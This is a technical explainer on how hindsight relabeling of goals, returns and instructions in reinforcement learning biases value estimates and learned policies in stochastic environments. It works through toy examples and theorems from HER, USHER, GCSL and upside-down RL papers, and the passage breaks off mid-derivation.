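# Bias from hindsight relabeling of goals and instructions when outcomes depend on luck

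## How hindsight relabeling works and where luck enters

Hindsight relabeling is a method of preparing training data for systems that learn by trial and error. A program, or sometimes an engineer, takes the record of an attempt, checks what the attempt produced, and replaces the original goal with one that this outcome satisfies. A model then trains on the edited record as though the new goal had been the original one. Researchers have applied the method to robot arms, game-playing programs and language models. Its weakness is that when chance helped produce the outcome, the edited record attributes the effect of chance to the action.

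Hindsight relabeling comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a program, called the agent, can learn to act from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent's surroundings, called the environment, are in some state, such as the positions of the objects on a table. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the policy that collected the training data is called the behavior policy. Many tasks assign a number, the reward, to each step, and the total reward of an attempt is its return. Other tasks set a goal, which is a condition that a state either meets or doesn't.

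An environment is stochastic if the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, and deterministic if it cannot. Here, luck means the part of an outcome determined by chance events in the environment rather than by the agent's actions. If an agent picks its actions by rolling dice, the rolls are part of its policy and don't count as luck. The bias from hindsight relabeling depends on this distinction.

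### What gets rewritten

The oldest of the examples here concerns a goal state. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, asked their readers to imagine learning to shoot a hockey puck into a net. The puck misses on the right. A standard learning algorithm concludes that these movements do not score, and learns little else. Yet the same movements would have scored had the net stood further to the right, so the learner can keep a second copy of the attempt with the net moved to where the puck went. The net's real position is the commanded goal, the one the agent was trying to reach. The place where the puck ended up is the achieved goal. (*Episodic Self-Imitation Learning with Hindsight* (2020) has the same pair under the names "desired" and "achieved".)

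A target return, the total reward that the agent is asked to obtain, can be rewritten in the same way. Suppose an agent aims for 100 points and gets 40. The record is useless as an example of how to get 100 points, but it looks like a perfect example of how to get 40. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) therefore relabels every step of an attempt with the value that the attempt actually delivered, and trains a model to predict the action from the state and that value. The user later asks the trained model for a high value. This approach is called return conditioning, and its best-known form is Decision Transformer, a 2021 model that treats states, actions and returns as one long sequence to predict.

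For a language model, the goal is a written instruction, and changing it to fit the output is called instruction relabeling. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats the prompt as the goal and each generated token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. In a multi-step example from *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), an agent must find a supplier below a price cap. It searches seven suppliers and returns one just above the cap, so it fails. But its comparison was complete and correct, so the same record can serve as a good answer to an instruction with a higher cap or no cap.

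People use relabeling because failures are plentiful and would otherwise go unused. If an agent is rewarded only for success and rarely succeeds, it may practice for a long time without getting any reward to learn from. According to Ding, standard pipelines for training language-model agents throw away 60–75% of the attempts they collect. Kumar and colleagues also wanted to avoid ordinary imitation's need for near-optimal expert demonstrations, since relabeled data can come from any policy, however poor.

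Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, describe the reasoning behind all hindsight relabeling methods as assuming that the recorded behavior was optimal for some task, then working out which one. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) treats any attempt as a successful demonstration of the goals it reached. If the attempt was a shot with a puck, this is hard to dispute as a description of where the puck went, but it doesn't show that the shot was a good way to send it there, because an expert demonstration and a fluke leave identical records.

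### What a model learns from relabeled attempts

The simplest use of relabeled data is imitation, which trains a model to predict the agent's action a from the state s and the achieved goal g. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them, the model learns p(a | s, g), the probability of action a given s and g. This is the fraction of recorded visits to s ending in g in which the agent took action a.

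Bayes' rule breaks this fraction into parts. Consider how often, starting from s, the agent takes a and also ends up with g. There are two ways to write that joint frequency:

p(a | s, g) · p(g | s) = p(g | s, a) · p(a | s)

Dividing by p(g | s), the overall frequency of the outcome, gives

p(a | s, g) = p(g | s, a) · p(a | s) / p(g | s)

The divisor is the same for every action, so it only makes the probabilities add up to one. What remains is

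p(a | s, g) ∝ p(g | s, a) · p(a | s)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The policy learned from relabeled data is thus a product of two things. One is p(g | s, a), how often the outcome followed the action. The other is p(a | s), how often the behavior policy tried the action at all.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derived this identity for methods that relabel with goals, rewards or language, and connected it to the standard notion of value. The value of an action for a goal is roughly the chance of reaching the goal after taking it, though their definition also discounts outcomes that come later. The factor p(g | s, a) is this chance when the behavior policy makes all the later choices. Imitation on relabeled data therefore shifts the behavior policy toward actions of higher value. This improves on the behavior policy if that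 policy did not depend on the goal, but it can still choose worse actions, because an action with poor odds keeps some probability as long as somebody tried it and it sometimes worked.

### A lamp and two buttons

A one-step example makes the size of the effect visible. Button A always lights a lamp. Button B lights it half the time, at random. The behavior policy presses each button equally often, and 200 presses come out, on average, like this:

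| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark | Presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Button B | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Hindsight relabeling sets each attempt's goal to the outcome that occurred, so 150 attempts have the goal "lamp lit", 100 with A and 50 with B. Given that goal, the trained model presses A two thirds of the time and B one third. The lamp then lights with probability 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 5/6, so imitation improves on the behavior policy's 3/4. But an agent that knew what the table shows would press A every time, and the lamp would always light.

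The other factor in the identity, how often the agent tried each action, can hurt performance more than this. Suppose the buttons stay the same but the behavior policy presses B nine times out of ten. The attempts that light the lamp now split between the reliable button and B in the ratio 0.10 to 0.45, so the model asked for a lit lamp presses B, the unreliable button, 82% of the time. The lamp lights in 59% of cases, barely more than the behavior policy's 55%.

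*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives a closely related example of success conditioning, which imitates only the attempts that met one fixed criterion and does not change the goal. Two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the behavior policy takes each half the time. Imitating the successes yields a policy that takes the actions with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, respectively, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always taking the better action would raise it to 0.505. The arithmetic is the same as for the lamp, so selecting on the outcome is evidently enough to produce the shortfall without relabeling.

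Instead of copying actions, a learner can use the same records to estimate the value of B for the goal "lamp lit". The attempts relabeled "lamp lit" include 50 presses of B, and the lamp lit in all 50, so the estimate is 1. The true value is 1/2. The estimate is too high because relabeling moved the 50 failures to "lamp dark", where they count as successes. Andrychowicz and colleagues also keep each attempt under its original goal, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the original goal was always "lamp lit" and the learner counts each attempt once under that goal and once under its new label, B has 150 entries under "lamp lit", of which 100 are successes, so the estimate is 2/3.

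### Two things called bias

Researchers call both of these faults "bias", so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

In one usage, the bias is an error in the learner's value estimates. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, call a learning algorithm unbiased when the true value function is a fixed point of its average update, meaning that a learner started at the correct values would, on average, stay there. If the lamp learner starts at the correct value of 1/2 for B and trains only on the lit attempts, every press of B among them pushes the estimate up and none pushes it down. The learner therefore comes to overestimate the action's chance of reaching the goal, which is called value overestimation. *USHER* (2022), a paper on correcting hindsight experience replay, calls this fault "hindsight bias". Blier and Ollivier also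 liken it to the psychological bias, people's tendency to see an event as having been predictable once it has happened.

In the other usage, "bias" means that the learned policy is wrong, even if the method never estimates value. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that a model trained by return conditioning keeps choosing a gamble over a sure reward of the same size, because some of the recorded gambles paid off. This happens however much data the model is trained on. The lamp model that presses B a third of the time has the same fault. The one-third figure follows from the true probabilities, so more data from the same behavior policy would only make the model's estimate of it more precise.

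Both errors persist with more data, but they have different sources. The value learner overestimates B's odds of success, putting them at 1. The imitator implicitly has the right odds, since the factor p(g | s, a) in its formula is 1 for A and 1/2 for B, but it uses them to weight past behavior when the task calls for picking the action with the higher odds. The value learner can also perform worse. If it has learned only from the lit attempts and takes the action with the highest estimated value, A and B tie at 1 and it may settle on B for good. The lamp then lights half the time, which is worse than the imitator's 5/6 and worse than pressing buttons at random.

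More attempts from the *same* behavior policy do not help the imitator, but attempts from the improved policy can. Suppose the model always aims for a lit lamp, and each round of training uses only the newest attempts. The odds of choosing A over B double each round, and the lamp lights with probability 5/6, then 9/10, then 17/18. The 2022 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues contains the general result that, with a single commanded outcome and exact updates, this loop reaches the optimal policy.

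This need not happen with several goals. Suppose the user asks for "lit" and "dark" equally often. After the first round, the model presses A two thirds of the time when asked for light and always presses B when asked for darkness. Across the new attempts, A accounts for one third of presses and B for two thirds. The lit attempts now split evenly between the buttons, so the model's success at lighting the lamp falls from 5/6 back to 3/4. It falls to 0.7 in the next round and keeps falling toward 1/2 as the model uses A less and less. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute such declines to pooling attempts made for different goals. In the lamp's case, pooling does harm only because B sometimes lights the lamp by luck. If B never lit the lamp, the lit attempts would include no presses of B, however many the model made when asked for darkness.

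### When every action has one fixed result

The last point also holds for other versions of B. If B always leaves the lamp dark, the lit attempts contain only A, so the imitator always presses A. If B always lights the lamp, the imitator presses both buttons equally often, which doesn't lower its success rate. The value estimates taken from the lit attempts are correct in both cases.

In longer attempts, p(g | s, a) can lie strictly between zero and one even in a deterministic environment, because the behavior policy may make a good first move and then bad ones. This variation comes from the agent's own choices, which a model can copy. Suppose a model imitates only the attempts that ended in g, and its input includes the current step of the attempt. Its first action is one that some successful attempt began with. Since the action has one fixed result, the model is now in the same state as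 that attempt was. Its next action again comes from an attempt that passed through this state and went on to g, and so on until the last action, which leads to g as it did in the record. In a stochastic environment, this argument fails at the first chance event. Imitation reproduces the actions but, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck". The successful records contain only the draws that went well, while the model gets a new draw that may go badly.

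Much the same holds for value estimates. In a deterministic environment, if one attempt reached g after taking a in s, repeating the same actions from s will reach g again, so recording a success does not overstate what is possible from there. Blier and Ollivier proved that hindsight experience replay is unbiased in deterministic environments where every goal can be reached from every starting state.

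This partly explains why the method looked so sound in early demonstrations. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced return conditioning with a shortest-path puzzle on a fixed graph, in which a model trained only on random walks produced optimal routes when conditioned on the highest return. A step along an edge of such a graph always ends at the same node, so a route that was short once is short every time. A model in a deterministic environment can still learn a needlessly long route or have too few attempts to learn from, but luck does not cause these problems.

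Hindsight relabeling doesn't introduce bias from luck in plain text generation, because the transitions are deterministic. In Russo's formulation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Relabeling can introduce this bias for an agent that searches the web for suppliers, because the same query can return different results on different days.

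## Overestimated values in hindsight experience replay, 2017 to 2022

The lamp learner that put button B's odds at 1 is a one-step version of hindsight experience replay, or HER. Andrychowicz and colleagues designed HER to be added to existing algorithms. It determines which records go into the memory that a value learner trains on, but doesn't change the learner. The overestimates come from combining HER with a value learner.

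### How the learner uses a stored step

Q-learning, a standard way to learn values, keeps an estimate Q(s, a, g) for every state s, action a and goal g. This is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and then acts as well as possible toward g. A reward t steps away counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below one. The learner works from transitions, which are records of single steps. Each contains the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and the goal g. From a transition the learner computes a target

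y = r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′, a′, g)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and then moves Q(s, a, g) a little way toward y.

Q-learning computes each target from the one next state that happened to follow. If chance decides between a good next state and a bad one, some targets are too high and others too low, and the estimate settles at their average. This average is correct as long as each next state is as frequent in the memory as it is in the environment.

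HER fills the memory as follows:

1. The agent receives a goal, makes an attempt, and stores every transition with that goal. The reward is 0 if the next state meets the goal and −1 if it doesn't.
2. HER picks further goals from the states that the attempt reached. For each one it stores a copy of the transition with the new goal and a recomputed reward.
3. The learner draws transitions at random from the memory, originals and copies mixed, and updates its estimates.

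Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four ways of picking the new goals. The best one used 4 or 8 states that the agent reached later in the same attempt. Using more states made results worse because too few of the original goals remained in the mix.

In a puzzle where the agent flips bits one at a time to match a target pattern, Q-learning with a neural network failed beyond 13 bits without HER but solved puzzles of up to 50 bits with it. On three simulated robot-arm tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box), the base algorithm solved none without HER and nearly mastered all three with it.

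The justification for the copies was that a goal influences what the agent does but not how the environment responds, so a learner can replay any attempt with any goal. This is right if the goal is picked without looking at the result, but HER picks it from what happened after the action. Lucky next states are therefore too common among the copies and unlucky ones too rare, as with the presses of B under "lamp lit", so the average target is too high.

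One of the four ways of picking goals nearly avoids this bias because it draws them from all the states seen so far in training, most of which have nothing to do with the transition being relabeled. However, the other three solved the pushing and pick-and-place tasks almost perfectly, and this one did not. Relabeling seems to help largely because the attempt actually reached the new goal, and that same link between goal and outcome lets luck bias the value estimates.

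### First warnings in 2018

Several of HER's inventors soon raised the problem. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues released simulated robot tasks and a list of open research problems, one of which was to develop an unbiased version of HER. They described an action that takes the agent to a random state and ends the attempt. Whichever state the agent reaches, relabeling makes the action look like a perfect way to get there. They suggested importance sampling, which gives less weight to records that are too common in the data, but feared it would make the updates too noisy.

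OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research*, the post that announced the release, says that the bias could in theory make training unstable but that the team had not seen this in practice. Their tasks were a poor test of this because they ran in a physics simulator, where the same movement from the same position normally has the same result.

In *ARCHER*, Lanka and Wu (2018) named the problem after the psychological hindsight bias but attributed it to a different cause. When HER copies a transition to a new goal, it keeps the original action. If the agent had been pursuing the new goal, its policy would probably have chosen a different action, so in their view the copy overstates how likely the original action is.

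This is true, but it isn't an error in Q-learning, because Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g, however rarely the policy would choose a. The mismatch also occurs in deterministic environments, where HER's value estimates are unbiased.

Lanka and Wu's correction multiplies the rewards by two constants:

- under the commanded goal, the reward is λ_r · r(s, a, g)
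- under the relabeled goal g_h, the reward is λ_h · r(s, a, g_h)

They choose the constants so that relabeled rewards are numerically larger. This means λ_h must exceed λ_r if success earns 1 and failure 0, but must be smaller than λ_r if success earns 0 and failure −1. The larger reward is supposed to push the policy toward the copied action until that action is as likely as the copy implies.

They tested this on two simulated tasks, placing the tip of a two-joint arm on a target and flicking a spinner so that it stops at a target. They used multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 2 and averaged each curve over five runs. Learning was fastest with the settings they recommend and slower with the reverse settings than with plain HER, although in some experiments plain HER eventually caught up with the recommended settings. They took this as confirmation of the bias. But the random elements they describe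 are the starting positions, the targets and noise in the agent's own choices. None of these changes the outcome of a given action, so the speedup may be real but isn't evidence about luck.

Suppose each attempt in the lamp example is again stored under both goals, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Plain HER then estimates B's value at 2/3 of A's, when it should be 1/2. Scaling the rewards changes both values by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 2/3 whatever the multipliers.

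If the reward for failure is −1, B's true value is −1/2, but plain HER estimates −1/3. ARCHER changes this estimate to −λ_r/3, which is exact when the multiplier λ_r is 1.5 and too pessimistic when it is 2. In general, the right multiplier for a button that works with probability p is 1 + p. Since no single constant is right for every action, ARCHER can at best offset the bias, and Lanka and Wu did not prove that it does more.

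### The freeze action

Blier and Ollivier developed the random-jump idea into a theorem (Theorem 1). It covers any environment with a finite number of states, where each state is also a possible goal and the agent earns 1 for every step it spends on its goal. An added action, a*, sends the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random and freezes it there for good. The theorem also assumes that the agent sometimes tries every action and sometimes visits every state, whatever its goal. Under these conditions, every fixed point of HER overestimates the value of a* for every goal and in every state where the agent isn't already frozen, so more training cannot correct the error.

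The proof starts with the frozen states. A frozen agent has only one possible next state, the one it is in, so relabeling can't distort anything there and the estimates are right. An agent frozen on its goal collects 1/(1 − γ) in total, and an agent frozen elsewhere collects nothing. The value of a* then depends on a single number, the fraction m of transitions in memory with action a* and goal g that landed on g:

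Q(s, a*, g) = R(s, g) + m · γ/(1 − γ)

Here R(s, g) is the reward for the current state, and the correct value of m is 1/S. Among the transitions in memory with this action and this goal, the agent landed on g with probability 1/S when g was the commanded goal, but every time when g was a relabeled goal. This is because a frozen agent never reaches any other state that HER could pick for relabeling. Mixing the two kinds of transitions gives an m above 1/S, which completes the proof.

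The gap can be very wide. On a board of 100 squares, suppose the agent can step to a neighboring square without fail, stay where it is, or use a*. If all goals are equally common, exploration ignores them, and four out of five entries in memory are relabeled (the ratio for k = 4), then a* lands on the goal 80.2% of the time in memory (0.8 + 0.2/100), compared with a true rate of 1%.

An overestimate matters only if it changes what the agent does. The theorem doesn't guarantee such a change, but one occurs on this board. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, the learner rates a* above walking whenever the goal is 12 or more steps away, so it gives up certain success for a 1% chance of success.

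### Why deterministic environments are safe

Theorem 2 is the guarantee already mentioned, for deterministic environments where the agent can reach every goal. The proof looks at how often each combination of s, a, s′ and g appears in memory. In general, HER makes s′ depend on g even when s and a are fixed. In a deterministic environment s and a leave only one possible s′, so the goal has nothing further to reveal about it. The frequencies therefore split into two factors:

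μ(s, a, s′, g) = w(s, a, g) · P(s′ | s, a)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ after action a in state s, and w(s, a, g) is how often the learner trains on that combination of state, action and goal g. Relabeling changes w but not P, so the average HER update is an ordinary Q-learning step on a squared error weighted by w. The full statement also requires an exploration policy that can take any action. Together with reachability, this gives every combination some weight, so no error persists for lack of training. With finitely many states, the true values are the only fixed point of the update.

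The proof also suggests a simple fix for stochastic environments. HER could relabel each transition only with the goal achieved in s, the state before the action. Blier and Ollivier point out that this removes the bias but also the benefit of relabeling, because the learner must again wait for rare rewards.

They ran their experiments on a torus, a space whose opposite edges join, so an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the other. At each step the agent moves forward or back along one axis, and the environment adds random noise. They compared HER with Q-learning on commanded goals only and with δ-DQN, their new method, running each five times.

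| Environment | Q-learning, commanded goals only | HER | δ-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, 4 dimensions | learns | learns fastest | learns |
| Torus, 4 dimensions, with freeze action | learns | fails | learns |
| Torus, 6 dimensions | fails | learns fastest | learns |
| FetchReach (a robot arm reaches for a point) | learns | learns fastest | learns |

With the freeze action available, HER learned to choose it every time. The first and third rows show that HER still did best on the plain torus, which is also stochastic. This is probably because the agent can correct a small unlucky push on its next step but can never undo a freeze. So Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition for trusting HER, and in practice HER can also work where chance events are small and reversible.

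### Rewards in the limit of zero size

δ-DQN removes the bias by doing without relabeled transitions, so it needs another way to cope with rare rewards. In a continuous space with n dimensions of noise, the chance of coming within a distance ε of a given goal shrinks like ε^n. Blier and Ollivier divide the reward by the volume of the region within ε of the goal and let ε go to zero. In this limit the reward's average contribution to the update has an exact formula, so the learner can add it directly without waiting for a hit.

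The quantity it learns is a density q(s, a, g), which for any fixed goal ranks the actions in the same order as Q does. For values stored in a table, each transition triggers two updates:

q(s, a, φ(s)) ← q(s, a, φ(s)) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η · (γ · max_a′ q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g))

φ(s) is the goal achieved in the current state, and η is a small step size. In a neural network, the same two changes multiply the gradient of q. The first line gives credit for where the agent already is, so the result of the action plays no part in it. The second line passes value back from the next state, but for a goal g drawn independently of the transition. An outcome can't influence which goal the learner trains on, so the average over next states stays correct. Blier and Ollivier proved that the average update points toward the true values in stochastic environments as well.

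The drawback is high variance, meaning that individual updates scatter widely around their correct average. The learner learns quickly from the first line about goals it has already reached. Information about all other goals has to spread through the second line, where a randomly drawn goal usually has little to do with the current state. Neural networks also fit q poorly because it must be enormous near the goal and tiny elsewhere.

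In the supplementary experiments, δ-DQN failed on tori of more than 15 dimensions, where HER still learned. δ-DQN also learned nothing on FetchPush, in which the robot arm pushes a cube to a target, although the arm often hit the cube by accident and HER learns the task easily. Blier and Ollivier thought that using goals more closely related to the current state, as HER does, might help, but they saw no obvious way to do this without bringing the bias back.

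### Weighting the relabeled transitions

In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues returned to the importance sampling that Plappert and colleagues had suggested. They kept HER's goals and calculated how much weight to give each relabeled transition.

Let F(g | s, a) be the probability that HER picks g as the new goal after the agent takes a in s, and let F(g | s′) be the same probability once the next state is known. (In full, both also depend on the goal the policy was pursuing and on the number of steps left.) By Bayes' rule, the next state s′ appears among transitions relabeled to g with frequency

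P(s′ | s, a) · F(g | s′) / F(g | s, a)

The ratio of the two F terms measures the distortion. For button B and the goal "lamp lit", the ratio is 1 divided by 1/2, or 2, so the lamp learner estimates the frequency of the lucky outcome as 1 when it is actually 1/2.

Dividing by this ratio would seem to solve the problem, but the ratio can be zero. The 50 presses of B that left the lamp dark never appear under "lamp lit", and no weight can bring back transitions that aren't there. USHER therefore draws a fraction α of its substitute goals uniformly from all possible goals, which restores some of the failures, and multiplies each transition's squared error by

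W = F(g | s, a) / (α · F(g | s, a) + (1 − α) · F(g | s′))

On the board of 100 squares with α = 1/2, just over half of the transitions with a* now land on the goal. W is about 0.02 for these transitions and 2 for the others, which makes the weighted share of hits exactly 1%. Schramm and colleagues proved the general identity behind this result. They consider an earlier reweighting method, Bias-Corrected HER, wrong because its derivation assumes that the next state is independent of the goal given s and a. This assumption holds in the environment but not in HER's memory.

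USHER also gives the value function two goals, one that the policy pursues and one that determines the reward, and relabels only the second. In a continuous goal space, a relabeled goal almost never equals the commanded one. The policy uses the values for which the two goals are equal, and these would then have the right fixed point even without weights. The weights are still useful because a neural network can carry errors from nearby goals over to these values.

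The version that Schramm and colleagues ran falls short of their proof because it has to estimate F, using a second output of the network, and because it clips W to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c to keep the variance down. They report that clipping causes negligible bias in most environments when c is above 1, but that performance was best with c at about 0.3, which keeps W between 0.77 and 1.3. With these weights, the learner on the 100-square board would put the odds of a* at 38%, far below HER's 80% but still far above 1%. Choosing c therefore still involves the bias/variance trade-off that Plappert and colleagues had worried about.

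Even so, USHER performed well. In a small grid world, a short route to the goal passed through squares with a 75% chance of stopping the robot. HER took this route, while USHER and ordinary Q-learning took the safe detour. In a driving task, HER ran the red light, while USHER waited. On the torus with the freeze action, HER froze every time, while USHER learned to reach its goals. Variance hampered δ-DDPG, a version of Blier and Ollivier's method for continuous actions, on that task. USHER also matched HER on three deterministic robot-arm tasks, including the cube-pushing task that δ-DQN had failed.

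In a simulated navigation task, a shortcut was sometimes blocked. HER kept driving into the obstacle and so succeeded about half the time, while USHER went around after hitting it once and succeeded nearly every time. On a physical robot, the two methods scored 6 out of 10 and 4 out of 10, but ten trials each are too few to tell them apart. USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update as HER, although running the simulations usually took longer than training.

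USHER's proof requires that the current state and action contain everything relevant to the next state. One experiment broke this condition. A robot threw a ball at a target, and in half of the attempts a wind that the robot could not observe blew the whole time. USHER hit the target 75% of the time, compared with 55% for HER, but its value estimates were too low.

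## Supervised learning on achieved goals, 2019 to 2025

In 2019 two groups dropped the value learner that hindsight experience replay relies on and trained agents only by imitating relabeled attempts. This is supervised learning, because the model learns to predict known answers, in this case the recorded actions. The trained model then collects new attempts, and the process repeats. Many researchers hoped that enough repetitions would produce the best policy.

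### Collect, relabel, imitate, repeat

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, called their method goal-conditioned supervised learning, or GCSL. An attempt lasts T steps and succeeds if the agent is in the goal state at the last one. The quantity to maximize is the success rate

J(π) = average over goals g of P(s_T = g when policy π pursues g)

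The policy π(a | s, g, h) gives the probability of action a in state s when the agent has h steps left to reach g. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent receives a goal, pursues it with the current policy, and records the attempt.
2. For every pair of moments t and t + h in the attempt, the program stores an example in which the state is s_t, the goal is s_{t+h}, h steps remain, and the correct action is a_t.
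3. The model trains on all examples stored so far and becomes the next policy.

An attempt of 50 steps, the length Ghosh and colleagues used, yields 1,225 such examples.

They tested GCSL on five simulated tasks: moving between rooms, pushing an object, landing a rocket, opening a door, and turning a valve with a robotic claw. It matched or beat a value learner with hindsight experience replay on all five. It also matched or beat PPO, a standard method that doesn't relabel, on every task except the door, where PPO did slightly better. GCSL learned much more slowly when all its data came from random actions than when it collected fresh attempts during training.

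Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning applies the same loop to return conditioning. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving the agent commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". The method is called upside-down because reward is an input and the action is the output, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards. Each pair of moments in the agent's history provides one training example, labeled with the reward obtained and the time elapsed between them, so a history of 1,000 steps gives about half a million examples. The command can also include a state to reach, and if it does and the time limit is fixed, the method is essentially GCSL.

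A companion paper, *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019), turned the proposal into a working algorithm. It stored only the highest-return attempts and, in each round, set target returns at or somewhat above the average of the best ones. Over 20 runs per task, the agent clearly beat two value-based methods at dodging fireballs in a video game. It also solved the rocket landing, though with a lower final score than one of those two methods, and was slower than its rivals at balancing a double pendulum. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of the attempt, the agent kept much of its performance, while most of the other methods became unstable or very slow.

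### A lower bound and an exact result

Ghosh and colleagues supported GCSL with two theorems. Theorem 3.1 assumes, for simplicity, that all attempts come from one old policy and that relabeling uses only the final state. GCSL then maximizes

J_GCSL(π) = average over recorded attempts of Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t, s_T, T − t)

This is the log-probability that the new policy gives to the recorded actions when the final state serves as the goal. The theorem relates it to the success rate:

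J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)d² + C

Here d is the largest total variation distance between the new and old policies over all states, goals and remaining times. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of actions. The constant C does not depend on π.

The proof starts from a known result on policy updates, which bounds J from below by a sum over the attempts that reached their commanded goals, with the penalty in d. Ghosh and colleagues then add the relabeled failures to this sum. Each failure contributes the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so adding it can only lower the sum. The result is J_GCSL plus terms that the policy can't influence.

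The inequality alone doesn't show that GCSL improves anything. J is a probability and can't be negative, and with discrete actions J_GCSL can't be positive, so the inequality holds with C = 0 for every policy in every environment. The theorem is useful only if raising J_GCSL also raises J, which depends on how much slack the second step of the proof introduces. Ghosh and colleagues showed that this slack vanishes if no attempt misses its goal, or if the attempts that miss have the same distribution as the ones that succeed. In a stochastic environment, even the best policy may miss often, and the misses may have a quite different distribution from the successes.

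Theorem 3.2 is stronger but requires a deterministic environment and an old policy that can take any action in any situation. If a trained policy is within total variation ε of the one that maximizes J_GCSL for every state, goal and remaining time, its success rate is less than εT below the best possible. With T = 50 steps and ε = 0.001, the gap is under five percentage points.

One can pair the two policies' random choices so that their actions differ with probability at most ε at each step, and therefore at any point in a T-step attempt with probability at most εT. If their actions never differ, both policies end in the same state in a deterministic environment. One round of imitation is therefore enough in principle, provided the data cover everything.

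### What Schmidhuber proposed for stochastic environments

Schmidhuber restricted the basic loop to deterministic environments. For stochastic ones, he proposed changing the label from the reward the agent received to the reward it could expect. In the lamp example, suppose a lit lamp gives a reward of 1. Every press of button A is then labeled 1 and every press of B is labeled 1/2, whether or not the lamp lit. All the examples labeled 1 are now presses of A, so a model asked for a reward of 1 no longer learns from lucky presses of B.

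If only the immediate reward is random, the program can easily correct for luck by keeping a running average of the reward for each state and action. If the next state is random too, a lucky transition may also raise the agent's later rewards, and averaging the reward at each visited state doesn't remove this effect. Schmidhuber's remedy was dynamic programming, which computes expected future rewards by working backwards through the possible next states. He acknowledged that this brings back central parts of traditional reinforcement learning, so his method loses much of the simplicity that made it attractive.

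He also suggested giving the model the current time as an input, so it could learn when a particular reward had occurred and be "not misled by a few lucky past experiences". This could work if the apparent randomness follows a hidden rule, such as a gamble paying off on every third try. If the gamble is truly random, knowing when it paid off before doesn't help predict the next try.

Srivastava and colleagues used the actual returns. They acknowledged that in a stochastic environment, relabeling "only provides example trajectories that can fulfill certain commands", and that these trajectories need not be optimal. They saw no harm from this in their experiments, and reasoned that when chance plays a limited role, the agent can often recover from an unexpected transition by reacting to its current state.

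### The recursion of 2022

The loop does not converge to the best policy in every environment, although Ghosh and colleagues' lower bound had raised hopes that it would. Štrupl, Faccio, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. They studied the version in which the agent starts afresh with every attempt, which includes GCSL. They assumed finitely many states and actions, unlimited data and a model that fits the data exactly, so any failure must come from the method itself.

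Their analysis writes one round of the loop as a formula. In round n the agent follows the policy π_n(a | s, h, g). The program takes stretches of h steps from the recorded attempts and relabels each one with the goal that it reached. The next policy is the frequency of each first action among the stretches that start in s and end in g. Applying Bayes' rule to this frequency, as for a single round of imitation, gives

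π_{n+1}(a | s, h, g) ∝ Q_A(s, h, a, g) · π_A(a | s, h)

The subscript A stands for "average". The second factor is the old policy averaged over everything that the agent was trying to do when it passed through s:

π_A(a | s, h) = Σ π_n(a | s, h′, g′) · P(h′, g′ | s, h)

The sum runs over all commanded goals g′ and all remaining times h′ of at least h. P(h′, g′ | s, h) is the share of h-step stretches from s in which the agent was pursuing g′ with h′ steps left. The factor Q_A(s, h, a, g) is the chance of being at g after h steps if the agent takes action a in s and chooses its later actions under the same mixture of commanded goals and remaining times. It resembles the usual value of an action but isn't the value for an agent that pursues g throughout.

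In this formula, only Q_A depends on the new goal g, since π_A is the same for every goal. If the agent had already learned opposite behaviors for two goals, π_A blends them, and multiplying by Q_A has to separate them again. This works with one step left in a deterministic environment, where Q_A is 1 for actions that lead to g and 0 for all others. With more randomness, the Q_A values of different actions move closer together, so multiplying by them restores less of the difference.

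### Why the loop cannot reach the optimum

Lemma 4.1 makes this precise for the last step of an attempt. It considers a state with two goals, g₀ and g₁, that have no best action in common. It also assumes that every action has some chance of reaching either goal, and that this chance is at least r times the best action's chance, where r is a fixed number above zero (1 − δ in the paper). Under these conditions, the loop's policies can't converge to optimal ones.

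To see why, consider how much of the averaged policy goes to the best actions for each goal. Since the two sets of actions don't overlap, the shares add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. Suppose this is the share for g₀. Before multiplication by Q_A, the odds in favor of a best action for g₀ are at most even. Multiplication can raise them by a factor of at most 1/r, because no other action's value is lower than r times the best. The new policy therefore chooses a best action for g₀ with probability at most

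1 / (1 + r)

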